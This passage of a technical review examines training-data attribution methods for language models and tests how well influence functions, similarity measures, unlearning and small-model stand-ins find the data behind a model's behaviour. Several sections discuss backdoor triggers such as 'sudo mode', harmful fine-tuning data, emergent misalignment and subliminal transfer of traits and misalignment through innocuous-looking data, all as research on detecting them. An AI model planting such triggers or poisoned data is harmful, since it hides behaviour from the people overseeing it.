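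Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tried to remove verbal clues more thoroughly. They continued pretraining nine models on text about invented subjects, based on 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles. They also wrote "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic and much of its wording but delete or change the facts needed for the answer. They asked plain questions, indirect questions, questions with irrelevant text added and questions set in a role-play. For each model and type of question, they took the best of eleven text-search methods. On average, the best method ranked the right article or a valid paraphrase in its top ten in 37.3% of cases, but in only 12.0% for indirect questions.

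A ranking model that they trained on labeled pairs of answers and documents raised the average to 52.2%. It learned from examples with known sources, which an auditor of a commercial model would not usually have. They did not test any gradient-based attribution methods and warn that a high rank is not definitive evidence that a document caused an answer.

### What happens without the labeled documents

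Yu and colleagues tested that distinction directly when they tried their changes on FTRACE. They fine-tuned mT5-small, which has 300 million parameters, and picked 50 facts that it had learned. In total, 11,522 training examples state these facts. They removed the same number of examples according to each method's ranking and fine-tuned again, with eight seeds for the attribution methods and three for the other two rows in the table. Models trained on all the data answered 86% of the 50 questions correctly. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell below that control.

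| Examples removed | Fall in accuracy, original score | Fall in accuracy, log-odds | Labeled examples removed, original score | Labeled examples removed, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked by TRAK | 8 | 40 | 13% | 24% |
| Top-ranked by EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 17% | 27% |
| Top-ranked by dot product of gradients | 7 | 22 | 8% | 17% |
| Top-ranked by BM25 | 15 | – | 76% | – |
| All examples that state the facts | 9 | – | 100% | – |

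Changing the loss helped all three attribution methods and made TRAK's effect 4.9 times as large. Choosing only the top ten tokens made little further difference. The gains are much larger than the standard errors of 2 to 4 points, so the improvement was not specific to the invented facts on which Yu and colleagues had developed the changes.

The last row is more troubling for fact tracing. Removing every example that states the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Removing the examples selected by EK-FAC's log-odds ranking, which included about a quarter of those that state the facts, lowered it by nearly five times as much. Park and colleagues saw the same pattern earlier on FTRACE. BM25 found the labeled examples far more often than TRAK did, but removing the examples TRAK selected hurt the model more.

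Some of the lost accuracy came from losing general patterns. Removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest also lowered accuracy by about 15 points on other facts with the same kind of relation, compared with 1 point after removing the labeled examples. Yu and colleagues think that some of the top-ranked examples teach the usual form of an answer for that relation. But accuracy on the 50 chosen facts fell about three times as much, so removing the top-ranked examples also had an effect specific to those facts. The model may have partly learned many of them in pretraining and needed only a little help from related sentences. It could also infer some facts. Akyürek and colleagues point out that a model can learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that says he was born in Honolulu, but their labels do not count such a sentence.

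Recall on FTRACE therefore measures agreement with labels that explain little of what the model would lose if it were retrained without the labeled examples. A method can score badly because it ranks influential but unlabeled examples first, and BM25 can score well by retrieving examples the model doesn't need. Using invented facts reduces this problem. The model in CATT could not know what f2 returns without the documents about f2, so those documents must matter as a group.

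Recall still doesn't measure the effect of any single document. Fifty documents about the same function are as redundant as the forty articles on Marie Curie, and a method that accurately predicted a leave-one-out effect near zero for each would score lower on recall. Like the LDS, recall also ignores the size of the predicted effects. A developer who wants to show someone where a statement appears in the training data can use fact tracing, and BM25 will often be enough. But high recall doesn't show that the model would stop making the statement without those documents.

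## Comparison with simple similarity measures

Gradient-based methods are worth their extra computation only if they find influential data that simple similarity measures miss. BM25's record on facts already casts doubt on whether they do. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared influence functions with representation similarity (RepSim) on three tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They found RepSim better on all three and concluded that influence functions perform poorly on large language models in most settings.

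### Three tasks that RepSim won

They used LoRA to fine-tune two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral. LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them, which leaves far fewer gradients to compute. They estimated influence with LiSSA and DataInf, and also tested the plain dot product of gradients. RepSim compared the final layer's activations at the last token.

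The harmful-data task used 20 harmful requests and answers mixed with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones. Models fine-tuned on these mixtures then answered new harmful requests, and each method ranked the training examples for those answers. Accuracy is how often the top-ranked example was harmful. Coverage is the share of harmful examples in the top 20.

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, the gradient-based methods were 82.5% to 95% accurate. The table shows the results when only 8% of the examples were harmful. A random ranking would then score about 8% on both measures.

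| Method | Llama 2, accuracy | Llama 2, coverage | Mistral, accuracy | Mistral, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of gradients | 0.1% | 13.4% | 21.2% | 10.7% |
| LiSSA | 0.3% | 14.3% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| DataInf | 7.3% | 13.6% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| RepSim | 97.7% | 51.3% | 96.0% | 16.1% |

For one answer about insider trading, DataInf ranked advice on recycling paper first, while RepSim ranked instructions for identity theft first. But about half of RepSim's top 20 examples for Llama 2 were harmless. For Mistral, RepSim found about three of the 20 harmful examples, and the gradient-based methods found about two.

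The other two tasks tested whether the top-ranked example belonged to the same class as the query or contained the same backdoor trigger, a phrase such as "sudo mode" that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The results below are for Llama 2. On a dataset with ten kinds of sentence transformation, such as reversing the order of the words, RepSim always chose an example of the right kind, while the gradient-based methods did so for 14% to 39% of queries. On arithmetic problems built from ten templates, every method scored at least 98%. In the backdoor task, the gradient-based methods were right for 72% or 73% of queries when there was a single trigger. With five triggers, their accuracy fell to between 26% and 43%, while RepSim's stayed at 100%.

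### Shared category and cause

Li and colleagues treated the examples in the query's category as the most influential, but did not check this by removing them and retraining the model. This choice favors RepSim, because examples in one category tend to have similar activations whether or not the model learned anything from them. The backdoor data made the task even easier, because the trigger came at the end of the prompt and several triggers had their own style of answer, with openings such as "Okey!" or "Sure daddy!".

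For the harmful data, however, the examples in the same category as the test requests did, as a group, also cause the model's behavior. Llama 2 complied with 0.24% of harmful test requests before fine-tuning, 0.48% after training on harmless examples alone and 90.48% after training on a mixture. Any one harmful example may have had little effect, since the other 19 trained the same behavior, but a harmless example, such as advice on recycling paper, is unlikely to have had more.

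Li and colleagues also ran a small retraining experiment on the classification datasets. They pooled the examples that each method ranked highest and fine-tuned new models on each pool. RepSim's choices gave better models for emotions and sentence transformations, and all methods did about equally well on arithmetic. This shows that RepSim chose better training sets, but not that it found the examples the original model had learned from. A method that ranks the same few examples first for every query would produce a small or repetitive pool, and a model trained on it would do badly for that reason alone.

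The experiments are also a narrow test of influence functions. LiSSA often runs for thousands of steps, but Li and colleagues used ten. LiSSA's accuracy was within one percentage point of the dot product's in 16 of 18 comparisons, so its curvature correction usually seems to have made little difference. DataInf also makes a crude approximation, and the experiments did not include EK-FAC.

EK-FAC might not have fixed the poor result. *DATE-LM* reports that, in tests of finding toxic or biased training data, EK-FAC and DataInf did better than the dot product, but RepSim and two methods using normalized gradients consistently did better than all three. The length of the gradients may be a larger problem than the curvature. An accuracy of 0.1% is far below the 8% expected by chance, and the simplest explanation is that a few harmless examples with long gradients ranked first for nearly every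 query. Scaling the gradients to length one would prevent that.

The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that DataInf, the dot product and briefly run LiSSA can miss examples that together clearly caused a behavior, in cases where RepSim finds at least one of them with much less computation. It doesn't establish that influence functions fail in general or that RepSim measures influence. RepSim failed on CATT's invented facts, for instance.

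### Three explanations for the failure

Li and colleagues offer three reasons for the poor results. One is that damping undoes the curvature correction. According to their theorem, when the Hessian $H$ has low rank, $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$, with an error of about $\lVert H\rVert/\lambda^2$. The influence function would then reduce to the dot product of gradients.

The proof expands the inverse as a series that converges only if $\lVert H\rVert$ is smaller than $\lambda$, and low rank doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the curvature is 10 in one direction and zero in all others, with $\lambda=0.1$. The inverse is then 10 in the flat directions but only about 0.1 in the curved one. It differs from a multiple of the identity only in the curved direction, but this difference matters because training gradients tend to lie in curved directions. The theorem may apply to some LoRA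 models with heavy damping, but it doesn't show that curvature corrections are useless in general.

Their next explanation is that nobody knows when a model has converged enough for the formula to apply. They computed scores at several points during fine-tuning. RepSim's accuracy stayed high, while DataInf's was low and unstable, rising and falling with that of the dot product. This is a real weakness, and it is consistent with the theory on models that stop training early.

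Their remaining explanation, which they consider the most fundamental, is that influence functions measure changes in parameters instead of behavior. Training Llama 2 on harmful data moved its parameters a distance of 0.13, and so did training on harmless data, though only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests. But an influence function scores only the part of the shift that affects the query, so two shifts of equal length can get very different scores.

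Li and colleagues also say that the standard formula applies directly because a language model's loss is strongly convex. The classical derivation requires convexity in the model's parameters, but the cross-entropy loss is convex only in the model's outputs. Correcting this error doesn't help influence functions, since it removes the usual justification for the formula. The experimental results don't depend on the convexity claim.

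### What a gradient adds to an activation

Gradient similarity and RepSim are more closely related than they look. Consider a single layer that multiplies its input activations $h$ by a weight matrix, and let $e$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is the matrix $e\,h^{\top}$. The dot product of the gradients for a query $q$ and a training example $z$ is therefore

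$$(e_q^{\top}e_z)\,(h_q^{\top}h_z).$$

The factor $h_q^{\top}h_z$ measures the similarity of the two texts' activations, and the factor $e_q^{\top}e_z$ compares the corrections that the texts would make to the layer's output. RepSim keeps only the activation similarity.

In the model's last layer, which turns activations into a score for each possible token, $e$ is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct token. Suppose the only tokens are "yes" and "no", the model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the query's answer is "yes". Two training examples each have an activation similarity of 0.9 with the query, but one is labeled "yes" and the other "no". RepSim scores both at 0.9. Gradient similarity scores the "yes" example at +0.45 and the "no" example at −0.45, so it distinguishes the helpful example from the harmful one.

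The same factor makes gradient scores shrink for memorized text, as they did in CATT. If the model predicts the "yes" example's answer with probability 0.99, the gradient score falls from 0.45 to 0.009, while RepSim's score stays at 0.9. Real gradients add up such products over many tokens and layers, so the relation is looser than in this example. Li and colleagues trained for up to 50 passes through the mixtures of harmful and harmless data, stopping early if the validation loss kept rising. Memorization could explain part of the difference between the methods in their experiments, although they didn't test this.

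Attribution methods that use different kinds of information often disagree. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven models fine-tuned with LoRA. The methods used gradients, the model's activations, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Scores from methods of the same type were moderately correlated. Agreement between types was low and varied by task, but it was stable across models.

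Schoenegger and Roth suggest that different types of method do about equally well on benchmarks because they agree on which of two examples matters more, even when their full rankings differ. Their test doesn't separate these two kinds of agreement very well. For each query, it uses the difference between two examples' scores under one method to predict which of them another method ranks higher. The predictor has a single weight, so it can only keep the first method's order or reverse it. Its accuracy is almost exactly $(1+|\tau|)/2$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation for that query, so a weak correlation of 0.2 gives an accuracy of 60%. A simpler explanation for the similar benchmark results is that a method can score well on many benchmarks by recognizing a category, which several kinds of method can do.

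### Similarity measures under the linear datamodeling score

Random-subset retraining leads to a very different assessment of untrained similarity measures. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) computed the LDS on four instruction datasets by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 100 random subsets of each.

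Their own method, AirRep, is a similarity measure trained on retraining results, starting from GTE-Small, a text-embedding model with 30 million parameters. They fine-tuned the language model separately on each of 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples and recorded its loss on held-out texts. AirRep learned to compare two subsets and give a higher score to the one that had produced the lower loss. Its training data included none of the test data.

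| Method | Average LDS | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirRep | 0.262 | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.461 |
| LoGra, largest version | 0.185 | 0.198 | 0.124 | 0.149 | 0.268 |
| LESS | 0.162 | 0.164 | 0.096 | 0.130 | 0.256 |
| TracIn | 0.113 | 0.148 | 0.092 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| TF-IDF, a score based on shared words | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.072 | 0.052 | 0.249 |
| GTE-Small without AirRep's training | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.268 |
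| The language model's last-layer activations | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.119 |

The method in the bottom row is close to the RepSim that did so well for Li and colleagues. Here it predicts almost nothing on three of the four datasets, and the gradient-based methods do much better. The reversal probably has more to do with the test than with the models, because finding one example from the right category is a different task from predicting the combined effect of thousands of examples, most of them unlike the query.

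SafeRLHF is the exception, with GTE-Small tying with LoGra. Its answers are labeled safe or unsafe, and random subsets contain slightly different shares of each. A measure that recognizes unsafe text could predict some of the outcomes from those shares alone, which may explain the tie. SafeRLHF also had the highest scores in the STRIDE experiments. Chance could explain that result, which came from five subsets, but it is a less likely explanation here, with 100.

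AirRep's lead is uneven too. It is clearly ahead of LoGra on Alpaca and SafeRLHF but nearly level on FLAN and Tulu. Part of the lead comes from the way it combines examples. Most methods add up the scores for a subset, but AirRep computes a weighted average of the examples' vectors:

$$\text{score}(S,q)=\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i\,v_q^{\top}v_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp|v_q^{\top}v_i|}{\sum_{j\in S}\exp|v_q^{\top}v_j|}.$$

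Here $v_q$ and $v_i$ are the vectors for the query and for training example $i$. If a subset has two examples whose dot products with the query are 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the subset scores 1.76. Adding a second copy of the relevant example raises the score only to 1.87, whereas a plain sum would double from 2 to 4. AirRep can therefore represent some of the redundancy that additive methods miss. Without this weighting, AirRep's average LDS was 0.198, only slightly above LoGra's 0.185. Adding a similar weighting to LoGra helped only marginally, so the weights seem to need training as well.

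AirRep is good evidence that a vector for each text can contain a lot of information about the effects of training. But the same embedding model did badly until Sun and colleagues trained it on the results of 10,000 fine-tuning runs, so AirRep is poor evidence that resemblance predicts those effects. Because it learns from the results of training runs, it is like a datamodel that can score new examples. What it learned also transfers to larger models to some extent. AirRep was trained only on results from the half-billion-parameter model, yet it predicted outcomes for models with up to 7 billion parameters about as well as the best gradient-based methods.

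Once trained, AirRep scores examples about 80 times faster than LoGra. Sun and colleagues estimate that the time saved makes up for the time taken by a smaller training run after about 475,000 examples. That smaller run is enough for AirRep to outperform a version of LoGra with vectors of similar size. Their tests cover only fine-tuning, and a pretraining version would need labels from a very large number of pretraining runs.

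They also repeated a category test like that of Li and colleagues. LoGra's top-ranked example came from the same task as the query for 85.4% of FLAN queries, compared with 50.6% for GTE-Small and 86.4% for AirRep. On SafeRLHF, GTE-Small matched the safety label best, at 90.6% compared with 83.2% for LoGra. A gradient-based method with normalization and a curvature correction can therefore recognize categories well, which is further evidence that the failures on Llama 2 and Mistral came partly from the versions tested. Although GTE-Small matched safety labels better than LoGra, the two methods are level on LDS.

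### Removing the data that each measure selects

Emergent misalignment allows another direct comparison because the fine-tuning data clearly causes the behavior. When Paulo and colleagues filtered bad advice, gradient cosine similarity did nearly as well as EK-FAC, so the curvature correction can have contributed little to EK-FAC's success there.

Their mixture of good and bad advice also shows that a category test and a retraining test can disagree. The harm classifier WildGuard ranked a random piece of bad advice above a random piece of good advice 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for EK-FAC, so it would easily win a test like that of Li and colleagues. Yet after retraining, EK-FAC's filter worked at least as well as WildGuard's. When all the training examples were bad advice, neither an example's loss nor its length predicted its influence well, so the attribution scores didn't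 simply reflect length or difficulty.

Rosser and Lee got the opposite result with their mixture of risky financial advice and harmless conversations, where a method based on activations beat EK-FAC. A probe, a simple classifier trained to recognize misaligned text from the model's activations, did better still and lowered the misalignment rate to 2.7%. They also took a training set of only coding problems and added the examples that probes and a language-model judge had linked to refusals, which was enough to make the model refuse again.

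Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a similar success with OLMo 2 7B. During training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the model learned to comply with some harmful requests that it had previously refused. Retraining without the examples that probes flagged significantly reduced this behavior.

Probes and judges did best when the harmful examples were recognizable and the rest of the data was harmless. EK-FAC did better when nearly everything looked harmful and the task was to find which examples mattered most. The studies also used different queries, which could account for some of the difference. These results therefore don't establish a general ranking of the methods.

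### From an influence function to an activation filter

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show how some of these inexpensive filters relate to influence functions. They replace the loss on the query with the strength of a concept in the model's activations. A direction $v$ in activation space represents the concept, such as "evil", and the dot product of $v$ with the activations $a$ measures its strength. With the sign chosen so that a positive score marks an example that strengthens the concept, the score is

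$$\text{score}_v(z,q)=-\nabla_\theta\big(v^{\top}a(q)\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

Let $J_q$ and $J_z$ be the matrices of derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters, for the query and the training example. By the chain rule, the gradient of the concept is $J_q^{\top}v$. The gradient of the training loss is $J_z^{\top}g_z$, where $g_z$ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the activations. The filters follow from four simplifications:

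1. Replace $H$ with the identity matrix. The score becomes $-v^{\top}J_qJ_z^{\top}g_z$.
2. Replace $J_qJ_z^{\top}$ with the identity as well, which leaves $-v^{\top}g_z$. The query no longer affects the score.
3. Replace $-g_z$ with the difference between the activations for the training answer and those for the model's own answer to the same prompt. The result is the projection difference, an existing method for predicting how data will change a model's character.
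4. Drop the model's own answer. The vector filter that remains is $v^{\top}a(z)$, which simply measures how strongly the training text activates the concept.

Kowal and colleagues call these filters first-order approximations of Concept Influence. The derivation shows what the filters have in common with Concept Influence but does not bound the error. For a single linear layer, $J_qJ_z^{\top}$ is the activation similarity $h_q^{\top}h_z$ times the identity, so replacing this product with the identity treats every training example as equally similar to the query. The last simplification ignores what the model already does, so a text can score highly even if the model would have written something similar and has little to learn from it.

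On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference took 142 seconds, and influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to estimate the inverse Hessian.

To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed. The flawed halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to arithmetic problems. The researchers removed data according to each ranking, retrained, and had another language model rate how evil or sycophantic the answers were. Concept Influence gave better results than ordinary influence functions. The low-compute filters also did better than influence functions when the training data was close to the behavior, as with medical advice and opinions.

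Part of the advantage comes from a better query. For a question about revenge whose answer mentioned identity checks and speech laws, influence functions gave the most weight to groups of training texts about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence selected texts about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. This supports the suspicion that single answers make poor queries for general behaviors, a weakness that could also have affected other removal experiments.

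The vector filter did best on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations. Training on all of it raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction score and an evil score of 0.8. The evil score generally rose with more training data, so some of the improvement may come from using less data.

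### Influential data that doesn't resemble the behavior

The filters did worse as the training data became less like the behavior. On the arithmetic dataset, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the flawed examples, and the projection difference became less reliable than influence functions. Wrong sums have no evil content for a filter to detect, even if training on many of them makes the model's other answers worse.

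Data that resembles a behavior may also contribute little to it. Rosser and Lee removed every pair of asterisks marking bold text from their fine-tuning data, and the retrained model used bold in as many of its answers as before.

Similarity predicts influence least well in distillation, where one model learns from another's output. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), a teacher model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those sequences came to prefer owls too. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student through data that looked harmless. The effect occurred only when the two models had the same base model.

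BM25 or an outside embedding model would give a number sequence the same score for every student model, but the sequence's effect depends on which student trains on it. No measure that uses only the text can predict this difference, which makes number sequences an especially useful example for comparing attribution methods.

Gradient similarity can, at least in a simplified case. Suppose the student has parameters $\theta$, and the teacher is the same model after one small training step of size $s$ that lowers the loss on the query "My favorite animal is the owl". The student learns to match the teacher's outputs on a prompt about numbers under squared error. If $F$ holds the derivatives of the student's outputs on that prompt with respect to its parameters, the student's training gradient is approximately $s\,F^{\top}F\,\nabla L(q,\theta)$. Its dot product with the query gradient is

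$$s\,\lVert F\,\nabla L(q,\theta)\rVert^2 ,$$

which can't be negative. It is positive whenever the teacher's step changed its answer to the prompt about numbers at all. Matching the teacher on numbers thus moves the student toward preferring owls, and gradient similarity detects this although the prompt never mentions an animal. If the student has a different base model, its gradient mostly reflects the general differences between the two models, and the dot product could have either sign.

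A real student learns from sampled numbers, not from the teacher's exact outputs, so chance would obscure much of the signal in any one sequence. A correct method might rank individual sequences poorly but still give thousands of them a clearly positive total. The signal should also weaken as the student comes to match its teacher, so a method that uses only the finished student could miss what early training checkpoints could still reveal.

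An experimenter could mix number sequences from the owl-loving teacher with sequences from the same model before it acquired the preference, and have each method rank them. Retraining the student without the top-ranked sequences would show whether the method had found the ones that caused its preference. The two sets look alike to a reader, so a method could not succeed by recognizing a category. RepSim is the most interesting simple measure to test because it uses the student's activations and might detect a difference that the text doesn't show.

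*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (November 2026) makes such experiments easier by describing how to reproduce inherited traits with open models. An experimenter samples answers from a teacher with a known trait and trains a student on them. One such teacher is Gemma 3 27B, which often expresses negative emotion. To test attribution, the experimenter could delete every answer that expresses negative emotion before training the student. If the student still acquired the trait, the remaining answers would have caused it, but a method based on resemblance would be unlikely to rank them highly.

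## Substitutes for retraining in models too large to retrain

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. Pretraining OLMo 3 7B on its 6 trillion tokens therefore takes about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. A GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 175,000 hours, or 20 years. Computing an LDS by retraining on 100 random halves of the data would take 50 times as long. Even Dai and colleagues, whose models had 67 million parameters, say they lacked the resources to run their retraining check at a larger scale.

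When a model is too large to retrain, researchers train the finished model a little further, make it unlearn some of its training text, or retrain a smaller model instead. Each substitute adds an assumption to those the attribution method already makes.

### A few more training steps

The tail-patch test takes an extra training step on the top-ranked examples. It can replace retraining only if the examples with the largest effect at the end of training are also the ones whose absence from the whole run would matter most. But models respond differently to data at different points in training. In *MathaMAGICal*, removing 1% of the text blocks typically changed the held-out loss 44 times as much in the first of four stretches of training as in the last.

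In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues compared the test with retraining from scratch. They trained one small GPT-2-style model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and another on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. Their attribution method, DABGO, trains the finished model for ten steps toward a generated text and, separately, for ten steps away from it. It then ranks the training examples by how much their loss differs between the two resulting models.

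Their version of the tail-patch score is the absolute change in the generated text's probability, as a percentage of the original probability, so decreases count as much as increases. The table shows the average change after one training step on the top 20 examples.

| Method | Wikipedia | Gutenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 8.9% | 42.8% |
| TrackStar | 10.3% | 60.6% |
| Gecko | 14.5% | 258.5% |
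| BM25 | 68.3% | 104.4% |
| DABGO | 76.7% | 470.7% |

The tail-patch test is biased toward gradient-based methods. This bias should be especially strong for DABGO, which also uses the effect of a few training steps to rank examples, so retraining is a more independent check.

For that check, Berdoz and colleagues took four texts generated by the Gutenberg model. They removed the 20, 50 or 100 training examples that each method ranked highest (0.1%, 0.3% or 0.6% of the data) and trained a new model each time. The average loss on the generated texts was consistently higher after removing DABGO's choices than after removing those of BM25, TrackStar or Gecko. DABGO also has the highest tail-patch score on this corpus, and they take this agreement as support for the score.

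A check this small can't support much. If the two tests were unrelated, the same method out of the four would still come first in both a quarter of the time. Using three group sizes adds little evidence, because the top 100 examples include the top 20. Berdoz and colleagues did not retrain with random examples removed as a comparison, and they report no repeats with other seeds.

The training examples also overlap. Each is 256 tokens long and a new one starts every 128 tokens, so almost every passage appears in two examples. Removing one example leaves its text in the neighboring ones, so a method that picks adjacent examples removes more text than one that picks scattered ones. The experiment is mild evidence that the method with the best tail-patch score finds influential text in a very small model, but it doesn't show that differences in the score match differences in the effect of retraining.

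Tail-patch tests can also rank the same methods differently. In the 8-billion-parameter model of Chang and colleagues, the training examples TrackStar retrieved had more than twice the effect of those BM25 retrieved. On Wikipedia text, Berdoz and colleagues found that BM25's examples had almost seven times the effect of TrackStar's. They omitted the curvature estimate that TrackStar computes from the queries, counted decreases in probability as influence, and traced whole generated sentences instead of short answers. Any of these differences could explain the reversal.

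Li and colleagues made a broader comparison in their work on LoRIF, computing the LDS from 100 random halves of the data. Across attribution methods, the LDS rose almost linearly with the tail-patch score, except for RepSim, which uses activations rather than gradients. They conclude that the tail-patch score can stand in for the LDS when a model is too large to retrain. Given the exception, the score may be a reasonable way to compare versions of a gradient-based method, but it is a poor way to decide whether gradients or activations work better.

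### Unlearning

*Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) defines exact unlearning as retraining a model without the text it should forget. Approximate unlearning instead changes the already trained model to approximate the same result. Using it to test attribution assumes that the changed model behaves like the retrained one. This is hard to verify. According to *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), the field has no standard measure of whether a language model has truly unlearned something, and no benchmark models that have unlearned it to different degrees.

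The result can also depend on the settings used for unlearning. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) introduced UnTrac, which makes a model unlearn one training dataset at a time and measures the change on a test set. UnTrac identified influential datasets more accurately than earlier methods, but it needed a high learning rate and enough training steps. A faster version was sensitive to the batch size, the learning rate and the number of steps. Retraining with the original settings avoids these choices.

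Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, used unlearning to check attribution in OLMo 3 7B. With TrackStar, they scored 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion unique documents in the model's pretraining data for influence on four benchmarks. They considered the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret, so they grouped the documents into 576 bins, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and averaged the scores in each bin.

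SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations. Its 576 averages had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those of any other benchmark, while the other three benchmarks had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. Customer-support text about literature had the highest average for SocialIQA but was below the mean for the other three.

To test the scores, Matlin and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters to make the model forget selected documents. At each step they computed one gradient on the documents to forget and another on a broad sample of documents to retain. They scaled both to length one and combined them as

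$$\frac{g_{\text{retain}}}{\lVert g_{\text{retain}}\rVert}-\frac{g_{\text{forget}}}{\lVert g_{\text{forget}}\rVert}.$$

Moving the parameters against this direction raises the loss on the forgotten documents while holding down the loss on the others. For each topic, the model was made to forget the 200 documents with the highest scores for a benchmark and, in a separate run, random documents from the same topic. The 24 topics and three seeds gave 72 comparisons per benchmark. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost after forgetting the high-scoring documents than after forgetting the random ones.

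| Benchmark | Accuracy before unlearning | Median extra loss (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM (science and mathematics knowledge) | 59.7% | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 75.2% | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | 83.4% | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Only the SocialIQA result is clear. Its p-value is about 0.00001 if the 72 comparisons are independent, but comparisons within a topic probably aren't. Averaging the three seeds for each topic raises the p-value to 0.022, which is still significant but much weaker evidence. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting the high-scoring documents did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones.

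Matlin and colleagues call the validation partial. The effect was weak, absent or reversed on three of the four benchmarks. They say unlearning provides evidence for patterns in groups of documents but doesn't show that any single document mattered. They also list repeats on two other 7-billion-parameter models but give no results for them.

The size of the random groups is also uncertain. The paper describes them as the same size as the high-scoring groups, but the project's data page, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), describes 1,000 random documents compared with 200 high-scoring ones.

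Another problem is that the main test compares documents within a topic, including topics with low average scores, instead of evaluating the map of 576 bins. It therefore tests the document scores that Matlin and colleagues had considered too noisy to interpret. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (2026), an earlier version of the paper, includes tests that come closer to evaluating the map, but their results are weaker. Forgetting documents from a single topic usually did no more damage than forgetting documents from the whole corpus.

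The earlier version also measures how specific the damage was. For the topic with the highest SocialIQA score, forgetting the top-ranked documents changed accuracy on SocialIQA 8.6 times as much as on the other benchmarks. The ratio was 11.6 for random documents from that topic and 14.4 for the top-ranked documents from any topic, so neither the ranking nor the topic made the damage more specific to SocialIQA in this test. In another comparison, with 2,000 documents per group, restricting the choice to one topic helped for SocialIQA but not for either part of MMLU.

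The loss of 1.6 points also can't be read as a prediction about retraining, because leaving the 200 selected documents out of pretraining would almost certainly not lower accuracy that much. Unlearning normally continued until the model predicted those documents as poorly as the original model had predicted shuffled versions of them. A model pretrained without them would still predict them about as well as other unfamiliar text, because it would have learned the language and the subject from other documents. The 200 documents are also only about one in six million of the unique documents in the corpus.

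Unlearning also ignores where the model learned something. Making a model forget one of the forty articles on Marie Curie could remove her birthplace from its answers, even though a model retrained without that article would still know it. Forgetting an article the model had never seen might have the same effect. An experimenter could test for this by making the model forget similar documents written after the training data was collected. If this did as much damage as forgetting the top-ranked training documents, unlearning would identify text related to an ability without showing which text produced it.

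### Smaller models as stand-ins

Retraining a smaller model gives a real counterfactual result, but only for that model. Applying the result to a large model assumes that changes in the data affect both models in the same way.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether changing the training data affects small and large language models similarly. They trained models of several sizes, from about 40 to 760 million parameters, on each of ten datasets. Six datasets each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia or books, and the other four came from data selection methods. For each of six test sets, they correlated the small models' losses with the largest models' losses across the ten training datasets.

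The correlations were generally high for models with 57 million parameters, which used 175 times less compute than the largest. The smallest models used 370 times less compute than the largest, and their correlations were also high on four of the test sets but weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test question answering. Khaddaj and colleagues plot the correlations but don't give the values in the text. On two tasks, small models predicted the large models' losses well even though their own answers were no better than guesses.

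This is good evidence about large changes in the data. A model trained only on books will differ from one trained only on scientific papers at any size, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Removing a few documents has a much smaller effect, which could differ between models of different sizes without lowering these correlations. The correlations were also less reliable for single test examples, which are closer to the queries used in attribution. Most examples in HellaSwag, which tests choosing the right ending for a passage, showed a high correlation, but many in SQuAD did not.

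Khaddaj and colleagues used only image classifiers to test directly whether attribution scores transfer between models. On ImageNet, they used TRAK scores from smaller models to predict the largest model's outputs after retraining on random subsets of the data. The LDS fell from 0.21 with the largest model's own scores to 0.19 with scores from models up to 1,000 times smaller. The smaller models' scores were therefore almost as accurate, but even the largest model's own scores were weak predictors. Khaddaj and colleagues warn that better attribution methods might transfer differently.

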